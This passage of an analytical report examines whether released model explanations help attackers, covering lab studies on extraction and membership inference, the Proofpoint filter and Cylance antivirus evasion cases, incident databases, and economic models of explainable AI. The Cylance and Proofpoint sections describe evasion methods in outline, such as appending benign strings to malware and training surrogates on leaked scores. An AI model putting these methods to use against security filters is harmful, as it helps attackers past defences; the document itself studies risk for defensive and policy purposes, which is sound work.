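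| Documented incident | Somebody with hostile intent carried out an attack | The reported distillation campaigns, if the companies' own accounts count |

The order reflects how realistic the evidence is, not how certain it is. A theorem is certain within its assumptions, while an incident proves only that someone attacked once, not how often attacks happen. Algebra is enough to show that one gradient reveals the weights of a linear model, but incidents would show whether attackers think the information is worth the effort.

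### What the laboratory studies add up to

Oksuz and colleagues cover research on copying and privacy up to 2 August 2026. Of their 25 studies, 13 are about extraction, nine about membership inference and four about inversion. (These add up to 26 because Kuppa and Le-Khac's 2021 paper covers both extraction and membership inference.)

The studies all used tabular records or images, except for one that used graphs. Counterfactuals appear in eight of the studies, and Shapley values and raw gradients in six each. A bank that explains credit decisions can therefore find research on similar services, but a company that explains the output of a speech recogniser will find almost none.

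The results can't be averaged or ranked because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, 93% fidelity, an AUC of 0.93 and an image-similarity score of 0.90 measure different things. Fidelity describes copying, the AUC describes membership inference, and the similarity score compares a reconstructed picture with the original. The similarity score could be high because the backgrounds match, even if the face is unrecognisable.

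Results on the same kind of attack are also hard to compare, because studies differ in the attacker's data, the surrogate's design and the precision of the predictions. Few of them isolate how much information the explanations leak beyond what the predictions already leak. Oksuz and colleagues propose a shared benchmark in which attackers with the same background knowledge would target the same model through different interfaces, such as labels only, scores, attributions and counterfactuals.

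Published attacks may also be more successful than typical ones. The review includes only studies that evaluate an attack using an explanation, and researchers whose attacks fail are less likely to publish. Many published attacks still fail, including Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks on the Adult dataset. The 25 studies therefore give strong evidence that explanations can leak information from many kinds of model, but they don't reliably show how much a particular service would leak.

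### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint sells software that filters out spam and malicious email. In 2019, researchers at a company called Silent Break Security noticed that the filter left its model's scores in the headers of emails, the technical lines that most mail programs hide. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and used them to train a copy of the model.

The researchers could examine the copy freely. They used it to learn what earned an email a good score, then wrote malicious emails that got past the real filter. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low".

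This attack targeted a real product, but it was not a crime. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which copies a record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI, classifies it as an exercise by researchers. They presented the work at a security conference, and Proofpoint published advisories about it.

Whether the scores count as an explanation depends on whether they rated single words or whole emails. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the filter gave every word in an email a numerical score and treated the email as spam if the overall score was too low. If the headers had listed each word's score, anyone who read them would have had a feature attribution. But MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue from which PromptRiskDB copied its record, describes the headers as containing the model's output scores. On that description the scores were predictions, since they showed how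 the filter rated an email but not why.

The researchers later used their copy to work out what the filter rewarded, so in Oksuz and colleagues' terms, they derived the explanation themselves. The Proofpoint case is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can do without a released explanation.

### The Cylance antivirus program

Cylance's antivirus program used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, describes how the firm fooled the program. The researchers switched on detailed logging, which made the program record a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the safest. A slightly altered version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, scored −852.

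They took the program's code apart to find out how it produced this score. The program converted each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings (short pieces of text) inside the file. The model contained a list of the strings that mattered, but only as hashes, which are codes computed from the text and hard to turn back into it.

The program also had a list of trusted files that could override the neural network, and one entry was named after a video game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had retrained the network to accept the game, in which case text from the game should make any file look safer. They bought the game, extracted about five megabytes of text and added it to the end of Mimikatz, whose score rose from −852 to 999. By checking the text against the model's hashes, they cut the addition to 60 kilobytes without losing the effect.

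The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the vulnerability centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a success rate of about 85%. It also reports that Cylance put the rate at 50% after its own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker with several malicious files could expect to get one through with very little effort.

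The score in the log was a prediction, not an explanation. The list of hashes resembled an explanation because it showed which features the model used, but Cylance had not released it as one. It was part of the model file, which customers had because the antivirus program ran on their computers. Skylight Cyber could read the model's internals, which most of the attackers in this report cannot do. The case shows how easily someone can fool a model after learning which features it relies on, but a rule against releasing explanations would not have prevented it.

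Researchers attacked Cylance, as they did Proofpoint. But according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019), Skylight published its report on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first. Cylance released a fix three days later, and SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the problem.

CERT/CC's notice, dated 1 August, mentions no criminal use of the method. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber made the full method public by publishing the list of strings, and said that it still worked on the home edition. The notice therefore can't show whether criminals used the method after that.

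### What the incident records contain

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, has recorded both cases in *ATLAS*. The catalogue mixes crimes with research. Of the ten cases numbered 8 to 17, only three clearly involve hostile intent. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist language. In another, someone published a malicious software package under the name of one used by PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and stole data from the computers that installed it. In the third, a man used forged identity documents, with photographs of himself in wigs, to get unemployment claims past an identity check. Most of the other seven are tests by researchers or by red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses.

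None of the ten attacks used a feature attribution, gradient or counterfactual released by the target. In one test, researchers fooled a malware detector made by the security company Kaspersky without any of these. They ran a collection of files through the detector, used its verdicts to train a surrogate model, and learned what the detector measured by taking apart the software on their own computer. Most of the malicious files that they altered to fool the surrogate also fooled the detector.

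MITRE also grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, but the grades are too broad to show whether an attack used an explanation. For example, MITRE grades acquiring a victim's public AI material as realised, but grades acquiring datasets, one form of that technique, only as demonstrated.

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, includes Skylight's report on Cylance, so an entry there doesn't mean that anyone attacked with hostile intent.

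Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine-learning systems. They took most of them from *ATLAS*, leaving out cases that had no other detailed source or relied on human effort alone, and added some well-known research. They looked for six reasons to doubt that a case represents a serious threat:

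1. The attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could have largely prevented it with ordinary measures outside machine learning.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting, with selected data and only part of a system.
5. Academics tested it in realistic conditions, or on a real system, but without malice.
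6. An outside party found the weakness and reported it to the victim, who fixed it.

| Case | Who carried it out | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Security researchers | 6 |
| Proofpoint filter | Security researchers | 2, 6 |
| Copying a translation model | Academics | 2, 4, 5 |
| Exposed data and code of a face-recognition company | Outsiders found it through a badly configured web service | 6 |
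| Patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | 1, 2, 4 |
| Sound that fools a voice-identification system | Academics | 2, 3, 4 |
| False invoices at a Chinese tax office | Criminals | 3 |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results | Microsoft, which disputed the charge | None |

Only the last two cases involve people accused of acting for gain, and neither depended on a model's explanation. The criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million. In 2011, Google accused Microsoft of tracking what people searched for and using Google's results in its own search engine. Raff and colleagues say this needed no machine learning.

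The third of the six reasons concerns whether the victim could have protected itself, but a $77 million theft is still real even if fingerprint checks might have prevented it. The fifth and sixth matter more here because they separate research from hostile attacks. The sixth doesn't fit the Cylance case well, though, because Skylight told the public before or at the same time as it told the company.

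Raff and colleagues argue, more debatably, that copying a commercial translation service would be so much work that a rival might as well build its own. The academics copied a model for a single pair of languages, but a commercial service handles more than 100 languages, or about 5,000 pairs, and a copy is at best as good as the original. If the reports of distillation campaigns are accurate, however, several companies decided that copying was worth the effort even on a huge scale. They used the copied material to improve their own models, so they were not choosing between stealing a whole model and building one.

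### Who actually receives explanations

One reason for the lack of incidents may be that few outsiders receive the kind of explanation the experiments assume. American lenders can meet their legal duty with a short list of reasons. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from advertising. Facebook showed a user three features that had led to an advert, though its system probably used dozens. Google Search told users only that an advert was based on their current search terms, which reveals nothing about how the model treated a particular person.

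None of these services supplies the numbers used in the strongest attacks. A list of three features without weights doesn't include gradients, Shapley values or a point on the decision boundary. More detailed explanations usually go to people inside the company. For example, a developer who deploys a model on a cloud platform can request its Shapley values and decide what, if anything, customers see.

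If this is the main reason, the lack of incidents is weak evidence that detailed explanations are safe. A lender that published exact Shapley values would give attackers an opportunity that most lenders have never given them.

### Cheaper ways to attack

Attackers also have simpler options. A malware author can use a packer, a widely available tool that disguises a program's contents, instead of working out which features a detector relies on. A loan applicant can forge a payslip. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers to change a diagnosis can edit the patient's record, which is much easier than altering a scan so that a model misreads it.

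Some attackers bypass the model. In one test described in *ATLAS*, a red team used a valid account to enter a company's network, found the model and its training data, and copied both by ordinary means. Guardio's *EchoSpoofing* describes a large phishing campaign that exploited the way Proofpoint relayed its customers' outgoing email, so the criminals did not have to fool Proofpoint's spam model.

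Attacks on models also become less reliable outside the laboratory. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything about it. Fooling one model also may not be enough. In a case that PromptRiskDB summarises, phishing websites evaded a model that looked for imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the detection system caught them.

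Attackers also exploit far fewer weaknesses in ordinary software than they could. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) reports that they used only a fraction of the tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities, and that a handful accounted for most attacks. One study found fewer than 20 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before the software's makers could fix them. Two of these accounted for two million attacks, while the rest were about 100,000 times rarer. Exploit kits, which criminals sell to one another, typically contained three or four exploits, and attackers used the same ones for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

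Allodi and Etalle explain part of this with a simple model of a break-in that has two stages. The whole target is worth V to the attacker, who can get a share α of that value from an easy first stage, such as buying a ready-made exploit and spreading ransomware. The second stage requires study of the particular target. It costs C₂, succeeds with probability p₂ and takes time t, and its value falls with delay at a rate δ. The attacker should continue only if

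$$p_2(1-\alpha)V e^{-\delta t} > C_2$$

In their example, V is 1,000, C₂ is 200, and p₂ and δ are both 0.8. If the easy stage yields half the value, the second stage is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.87 units of time. The second stage is never worthwhile if the easy stage yields three-quarters of the value or more.

Allodi and Etalle had industrial control systems in mind, but an attack that uses explanations often has a similar second stage, in which the attacker queries a model and trains a surrogate. Suppose explanations halve the cost of this stage, from 200 to 100. An attacker with half the value still to gain now has about 1.73 units of time, twice as much as before. But an attacker who can already get 90% of the value in the easy stage will still stop there, so explanations can make an attack much cheaper without causing more attacks.

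This could change quickly if someone built an easy-to-use tool for one of these attacks. Criminals who buy exploit kits don't need to understand the exploits, and they could use such a tool without understanding Shapley values. The code for the Proofpoint attack is already public. If these attacks follow the same pattern as software vulnerabilities, criminals will ignore most published methods but may use one or two heavily.

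### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

Some attacks may have gone undetected. Membership inference and working back from a stolen report can take so few queries that even a lender with perfect records would see only ordinary requests.

Copying a model produces more traffic, but the amount varies widely. The language-model companies say they found campaigns of up to 151 million exchanges. Aïvodji and colleagues copied a census model with 1,000 queries, which would be much harder to notice.

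Victims often discover evasion eventually, when a loan goes unpaid or malware starts to damage files. They learn that the model made a mistake, but not how the attacker knew what to change. An investigator who found a false income on an application could hardly tell whether the applicant had used a counterfactual explanation or had guessed that a higher income would help.

Many companies would not have been looking for such attacks. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, of which only six were ready to assign staff to making their models resistant to attack. They also cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, as evidence that most practitioners knew nothing about attacks on machine-learning models. The title of the 2021 study quotes one practitioner: "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems". Awareness may have grown since then, and these surveys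 did not ask specifically about explanations. But they do suggest that few companies were in a position to discover an attack that used explanations when researchers were developing most of these methods.

A company that does discover an attack may keep it secret, since publicity could embarrass it and show other attackers what to try. European law generally requires companies to notify the regulator of personal-data breaches that put people at risk, but copying a model does not necessarily involve personal data. The companies that reported distillation had reasons to speak out that an ordinary lender might not share, including a wish for government action.

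### What the silence can rule out

Mohammadi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no study documenting that explanations had helped anyone carry out an attack. Laboratory studies had already shown that explanations can help attackers, so the claim is easier to defend if it refers only to hostile attacks on deployed systems. Of the cases above, only the disputed distillation campaigns might contradict this narrower claim.

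How much this silence means depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose that N attacks have taken place and that each has the same independent chance d of ending up in a public record that mentions the explanation. The probability of finding no such record is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If d is 20%, the probability falls below 5% after 14 attacks, so the lack of records would be good evidence that few attacks have happened. If d is 1%, reaching that threshold takes about 300 attacks, and if d is 0.1%, about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that a search would find any record that exists.

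Nobody knows the value of d, but it must differ greatly between attacks. A campaign that sends millions of requests is fairly likely to be discovered, so the lack of reports about mass copying of credit models probably means that it is rare. When someone uses a stolen report to infer a person's income, d may be close to zero, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence that this is rare.

A lack of attacks is also weaker evidence of safety when attackers have had few opportunities. A thousand lenders that each give applicants four general reasons could go years without an attack that uses explanations, because the reasons give an attacker so little to use. Their record would be a poor guide for a lender that planned to send every applicant exact Shapley values.

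## Why do economic models of explainable AI leave these attacks out?

Mohammadi and colleagues studied who gains and who loses when companies must explain their models' decisions. They gave the lack of recorded attacks as a reason to leave attackers out of their economic analysis. They argue that forcing companies to explain everything can hurt the customers the rule is meant to help. Their paper appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2025, after circulating for several years as a preprint.

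### Two firms and their customers

In the preprint, two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. Their explanations have a level, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A lender that explains six of the eight features on its application form has a level of 0.75. Explanations also have a method. One firm might use SHAP and the other LIME, or one might give counterfactuals and the other a list of reasons.

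Customers differ in how much they will pay for quality and in which method suits them. Mohammadi and colleagues represent the second difference with a Hotelling line, a standard device in economics that turns differences in taste into distances. Customer j stands at a point x_j between 0 and 1, and firm i's method is at e_i. Customer j's gain from buying from firm i is

$$u_{ij} = V_j + \theta_j q_i - p_i - c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = t(1-\xi_i)\,|x_j - e_i|$$

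V_j is the customer's basic value for the product, q_i is its quality, θ_j (between 0 and 1) is how much the customer cares about quality, and p_i is the price. The last term, c_ij, is the cost of a poorly fitting explanation, and t scales it. If t is £144, an arbitrary figure, a customer who stands a quarter of the line away from a firm with a level of 0.5 loses £144 × 0.5 × 0.25, or £18. If the firm explained everything, the loss would be zero wherever the customer stood.

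The firms choose their methods before the game begins. They then decide, in three stages, whether to offer explanations at the level the regulator has set, what quality to offer (at a cost of βq²), and what price to charge. Prices come last because firms can change them most easily. Mohammadi and colleagues solve the game backwards, starting with the prices that would follow from any pair of qualities. If explanations are mandatory, the game skips the first stage and both firms explain at the regulator's level.

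### Why full explanation could backfire

Two lenders can both charge higher prices when their explanations suit different people, because each has customers who would find the other's explanations less useful. As both lenders explain more, customers have less reason to prefer one over the other, so the lenders have to compete on price. In the model, the difference between the lenders is t(1 − ξ)|e₁ − e₂|, which shrinks to zero as ξ approaches 1.

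Suppose the firms' methods are at opposite ends of the line, both firms must explain at level ξ, and customers choose mainly by explanation. The equations then give both firms the same quality, 1/(12β), and the same price, t(1 − ξ). Each firm's profit, per customer in the market, is

$$\pi = \frac{t(1-\xi)}{2} - \frac{1}{144\beta}$$

The first term is the revenue from half the customers and the second is the cost of quality. If β is 1/144, quality costs each firm £1.

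| Explanation level | Price | Revenue per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £72.00 | £36.00 | £35.00 |
| 0.9 | £14.40 | £7.20 | £6.20 |
| 1 | £0 | £0 | −£1.00 |

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that firms facing such losses would leave the market, and customers would lose the product. But in their model, mandatory explanations generally make society better off, as long as the regulator chooses the level carefully.

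The price effect is standard economics, but the exit is doubtful. When both firms explain everything, the last term of the utility function is zero, so t no longer affects what anyone buys. Yet the preprint's conditions rule out a profitable outcome at full explanation whenever βt exceeds 4/9, as it does in this example. This looks like a mistake, because one firm can still sell a good product while the other sells a cheap one. The preprint's own formulas for a market divided by quality give the two firms profits of 4/(81β) and 2/(81β), or about £7.11 and £3.56 here. Both firms would earn much less at full explanation than at a level of 0.5, but they would not be driven out of the market.

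The published version makes a more moderate claim. Mohammadi and colleagues now have the regulator maximise consumer surplus, which is what customers gain after paying, instead of total welfare, which also counts profits. They conclude that requiring full explanations could make firms and consumers worse off, and that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, a university article about the accepted paper, Davis describes another way full explanations could leave customers worse off. Customers might prefer less than full explanation from one or both firms because the firms would then offer better products.

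### The stated reasons

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that companies may refuse to explain their decisions for fear of stolen intellectual property, copycats and attacks. But they know of no study documenting that explanations have enabled such attacks, so they "consciously choose not to model adversarial threats". Later they accept that someone can steal a model from its inputs and outputs alone, but they know of no research showing that explanations have led to theft or attacks "in practice".

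They also class stolen intellectual property and attacks as "non-economic factors", unlike price, quality and explanations. They set the cost of adopting an explanation method to zero because SHAP and LIME are free software. For future work, they recommend studying attacks, model privacy and customers who game the system.

The published paper may word this differently. Its reference list still includes the papers by Galli and colleagues and by Kuppa and Le-Khac that the preprint cited on attacks, so Mohammadi and colleagues probably still discuss the subject. The list no longer includes the preprint's two sources on stealing models from their outputs, or its one source on companies' reasons for not giving explanations. The published abstract doesn't mention attackers.

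### Do the reasons hold up?

When the preprint appeared in 2022, the claim about missing evidence was true only with the qualifier "in practice", because by 2019 Milli and colleagues and Shokri and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that explanations can help attackers. Neither of the two papers the preprint cites on this point tests whether explanations help attackers.

The preprint already cited a more relevant paper, Patel and colleagues' work on private explanations, but only as an example of calls for full transparency. The published version's reference list omits it.

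Theft also seems wrongly classed as non-economic. A rival who copies a lender's credit model can enter the market without paying to develop one, and the lender then has to cut its prices or lose customers. The economic model is about this kind of price competition. Perhaps Mohammadi and colleagues meant that the size of the loss depends on technical facts outside economics, which would be a fairer reason for leaving theft out.

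Free software makes an explanation method cheap to install, but the information its explanations reveal may still be valuable. In a footnote, Mohammadi and colleagues consider a fixed cost of explaining and conclude that it would not matter in a market divided by quality, because profits there are the same with or without explanations. But if profits are otherwise equal, even a small cost makes both firms better off when neither explains. A firm that stopped explaining on its own might still lose customers, but the equal profits don't show that it would.

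The authors could defend leaving out attacks better than they do. They wanted to challenge the view that full explanation benefits everyone once implementation costs, model privacy and manipulation are set aside. Leaving out those costs favours full explanation, yet they still found cases in which it did harm. Attack losses borne by the firms would have given the firms another reason to explain less. This argument supports only the main result, not the model's precise recommended levels of explanation or its comparisons between mandatory and optional rules.

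The modelers also had no attack rate to use. Nobody knows how many explanation-based attacks go unrecorded, so any figure would have been a guess, and readers might have remembered the result but not that it depended on a guess.

The model was already hard to solve without attackers. For optional explanations, some welfare formulas were so complicated that Mohammadi and colleagues had to compare outcomes by simulation at 40,000 points. When they let firms choose their levels freely, they could solve the full model for only one of its two kinds of market. For the other, they used a simplified version in which each firm chooses between two prices and two qualities.

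Even with a known attack rate, the economic model would need a better measure of explanations. A lender that ranks all three features on its form and a lender that sends exact Shapley values for them could both have an explanation level (ξ) of 1. An attacker would learn very little from the ranking but could work out the weights of a linear model from two sets of Shapley values. Mohammadi and colleagues avoided modelling particular explanation methods so that their results would also cover future ones, but this means ξ can't measure how much an explanation leaks.

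### Customers who game the algorithm

Economists and computer scientists do study one kind of adversary in detail, the person who changes their behaviour or answers to get a better result from a decision rule. This field, called strategic classification, usually treats the problem as a game between an applicant and a decision-maker. The applicant chooses the answers whose benefit most exceeds the effort or expense of changing them, and the decision-maker chooses a rule with that response in mind.

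The invented lender passes anyone who scores 50, and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.8 points. Suppose a loan is worth £1,500 to an applicant, and faking each £1,000 of income costs £100 in forged paperwork. A dishonest applicant will fake up to £15,000 of income, which adds 12 points. The lender could raise the pass mark to 62, but it would then refuse honest applicants who score between 50 and 62.

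Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure this damage as the designer's cost when users can see the algorithm and respond to it, divided by the cost when the algorithm is hidden. A ratio above one means that transparency hurts the designer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, show that a firm can also gain when people game its algorithm. Their example is an employer who wants to hire productive people and can observe two features of each candidate. The causal feature makes people more productive and is easier for talented candidates to improve. The correlational feature has no effect on productivity, but talented candidates are more likely to have it. Anyone who knows about the correlational feature can acquire it very easily, so it seems like the worst thing to reveal.

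A made-up example shows how the firm can gain. Suppose the causal feature is weeks of training, and each week costs talented candidates £1,000 and other candidates £2,000. The correlational feature is having applied through a particular website, which only talented candidates happen to use. The job is worth £10,000 to anyone who gets it. While the algorithm is secret, the firm hires talented candidates because they used the website, so they have no reason to train. Once the firm publishes the algorithm, everybody uses the website, so it no longer distinguishes talented candidates from the others. Talented candidates now have to train for slightly more than five weeks, because matching that would cost the others more than the job is worth. The firm hires the same people as before, but they are better trained.

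The new employees are about £5,000 worse off than under secrecy. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers transparency, the candidates prefer an opaque algorithm. If the other candidates can train almost as cheaply as the talented ones, both groups train and the firm can't tell them apart, but it may still gain if training raises productivity enough. The firm may even have more reason to publish when the correlational feature predicts talent well, because candidates who can rely on that feature neglect their training.

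In many such games, the firm commits to a rule first and the candidates respond, and moving first can itself be an advantage. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a type of equilibrium that doesn't give the firm this advantage, so a first-mover advantage can't explain why the firm gains from publishing.

Transparency in this model means publishing the features and their weights, so competitors can copy the algorithm without having to steal it. Wang and colleagues open by comparing companies' secret algorithms to the recipes of KFC and Coca-Cola, which companies keep secret from rivals rather than customers. But the model has only one firm and does not count any loss to it from others copying its algorithm.

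### Why gaming is easier to model than theft

Economic models of explainable AI already include the people who might game the system, such as a candidate who wants a job or an applicant who wants a loan. To model gaming, an economist only has to add the cost of changing a feature. These models therefore cover some evasion, such as faking an income.

Gaming also has effects that the lender can see. When borrowers who faked their incomes default, the lender can collect new data and change its rule, and applicants can respond again. An economist can look for an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy. But a lender may never notice that someone has copied its model, in which case it would not respond.

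To include theft, an economist would have to add a thief who may be neither a customer nor an existing competitor. The economist would also have to specify what the thief's queries cost, what an imperfect copy is worth, and how much business the original firm loses to it. Much of that loss would come after the firm released its explanations, but the two firms in Mohammadi and colleagues' model set their prices only once.

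Privacy loss is even harder to model, because the victim may not take part in the market. For example, a hospital may have trained its model years ago on the record of someone who is no longer a patient. That person's loss has no market price, and the hospital may bear none of it unless a court or regulator makes it pay. An economic model could therefore describe the hospital's incentives accurately and still leave out the harm.

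### What other models include

In some economic models, the explanation goes to a regulator instead of the public. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's model. It finds that restricting lenders to models simple enough to be fully transparent is inefficient when the lender's interests don't differ too much from the regulator's and the best model is sufficiently complex. Allowing complex models and inspecting them with tools aimed at a particular problem, such as racial disparities, is better. The adversary is the lender, and the abstract mentions no outside attacker.

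Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, also study a firm and a regulator. The firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm (x) and how likely it is to comply with the law (p), so as to minimise

$$C(x) + \Psi(x, p) + (1-p)\,m\,\eta(x)\,F$$

C(x) is the direct cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is, and Ψ(x, p) is the cost of complying. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit finds the misconduct (η(x)), and the fine (F). Explainability helps the firm find its own mistakes, but it can also help the auditor find them. If it helps the auditor enough, the firm makes its algorithm harder to understand.

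Lambin and Raizonville don't include an attacker either, but they note that their cost term, C(x), can cover any private cost of explainability. An economist could therefore include the expected loss from theft in C(x), without modeling the thief separately or knowing the attack rate, and see how the results change as the cost rises. This weakens the argument that a model can't account for attacks until someone has measured them. But C(x) covers only the firm's own losses, so it would still leave out the harm to a person whose medical record leaked.

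Other researchers design explanations for people who will act on them. *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (2025) and *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2026) both start from the problem that a partial explanation can mislead people into actions that harm them. For example, a loan applicant might pay off a debt because an explanation mentioned it, and get refused again. The 2025 paper shows that, under certain conditions, recommending an action is enough to avoid this. The recommendation is meant to protect the applicant from bad advice, but an attacker could still collect such recommendations to copy the lender's model, because "Raise your income to £40,000" is also a counterfactual.

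Computer-security researchers have built game-theoretic models that do include attacks using explanations. *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (2022) describes a service that doesn't know whether its user is honest or malicious. A malicious user imitates an honest one while collecting explanations, and decides when to attack.

Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks*, apply the same idea to the variance threshold that Shokri and colleagues used to separate members from non-members. The attacker doesn't know the right threshold and tries to find it through repeated queries. The service updates its belief about the user and can add noise to the explanations. Kumari and colleagues assume that the variance s follows a geometric Brownian motion, a kind of random path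 that economists often use for share prices:

$$ds = a\,s\,dt + b\,s\,dW$$

Here a sets the average growth of s over time t, b sets the size of the random shocks, and W is the source of randomness. Under this assumption, the paper proves that an optimal threshold exists and works out when the game has a unique equilibrium. In its simulations, the attacker's success depended on the explanation method, the number of input features, the size of the model and how long the model had been trained.

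The assumption is strong, because an attacker chooses which records to submit and the variance need not drift upwards like a share price. Still, the game shows that researchers can model a privacy attack mathematically. It has only two players, the service and one user, and would be much harder to solve with a second firm and a choice of prices, as in Mohammadi and colleagues' market.

| Model | Who gets the information | Gaming by users | Copying and privacy attacks |
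|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Customers | Left to future work | Excluded, with reasons |
| Wang and colleagues | Job candidates | Included | No such attacker in the model |
| Akyol and colleagues | Users | Included | No such attacker in the model |
| *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* | Users | Included | Not part of the stated problem |
| Blattner and colleagues | Regulator | Not part of the stated problem | Not mentioned in the abstract |
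| Lambin and Raizonville | Firm and regulator | No users in the model | No attacker, but a cost term could cover the firm's losses |
| Kumari and colleagues | A user who may be malicious | Not the subject | Membership inference included |

Economists do consider some adversaries. Several of these models include people who game an algorithm, and two include firms that may work against a regulator. None includes copying or privacy attacks, and only Mohammadi and colleagues give reasons for leaving them out. The omission matters less when explanations go only to a regulator, because an attacker would first have to steal them from the regulator or the firm.

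Seven models are also too few to show how often economists leave these attacks out, especially since nobody selected them systematically. They support the narrower claim that well-developed models of explanation and transparency can appear in journals such as *Marketing Science* and *Management Science*, where Wang and colleagues' paper was published, without accounting for the harm from theft or lost privacy.

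## What would change if economic models counted these attacks?

The simplest way to include an attack in an economic model is to multiply its probability by its cost. Raff and colleagues call this the risk exposure and use it to decide whether a company should pay for a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool. The same calculation works for attacks that use explanations, although Raff and colleagues don't discuss explanations.

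### When a robust model pays

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore weak patterns that help prediction but are easy to exploit. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and attackers submit a share p of all inputs. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attackers' inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models then cost the same per prediction when

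$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Collecting the terms for attacks on one side and those for ordinary mistakes on the other gives

$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

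If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The company can therefore give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

It is unrealistic to assume that a successful attack costs a lender the same as an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues point out that an ordinary borrower who should have been refused may still repay, or a court may recover the money, whereas a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to 8.7 points.

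Robust models also need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train. If every error costs c, the robust model saves c(pA − z) per prediction before the cost of the extra training. If c is £1,000 and the robust model is half a percentage point less accurate, it saves £4.50 per application. Over 10,000 applications that is £45,000, so the robust model saves money overall only if the extra training costs less than that.

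(Two of the later equations in the paper contain slips: one lacks a z and another has a minus sign instead of a plus. The equal-cost results are still correct. But Raff and colleagues also say that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and by their own first equation the saving grows with A.)

They rate evasion as realistic and poisoning as unrealistic. They group model theft with the recovery of training data and rate both as solvable, mainly because of differential privacy, although they concede that it doesn't fully prevent theft. They rate all these attacks as impractical if the attacker already knows everything about the model. The ratings are their own judgements about an average company, with exceptions for banks, governments and firms that supply models to others, so the invented lender should be more cautious than the ratings suggest.

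Companies can estimate p for some attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions to put a probable upper limit on the share of attacks. If a lender checks 300 randomly chosen applications and finds no fraud, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 1%. This works for evasion, which produces wrong decisions, but not for copying or membership inference, where every reply may be correct.

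### Does a thief always lag behind?

Raff and colleagues have the same doubts about model theft in general as about copying a translation service, arguing that the thief is always behind the original. They cite a GPT language model that, by their account, OpenAI licensed to Microsoft for $1 billion. A year later, open-source developers released a free model that reproduced much of its capability.

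That example shows that a rival could build a similar model, but not that building one was cheaper than copying an existing one. If the reports of distillation campaigns are accurate, those campaigns are evidence against the argument.

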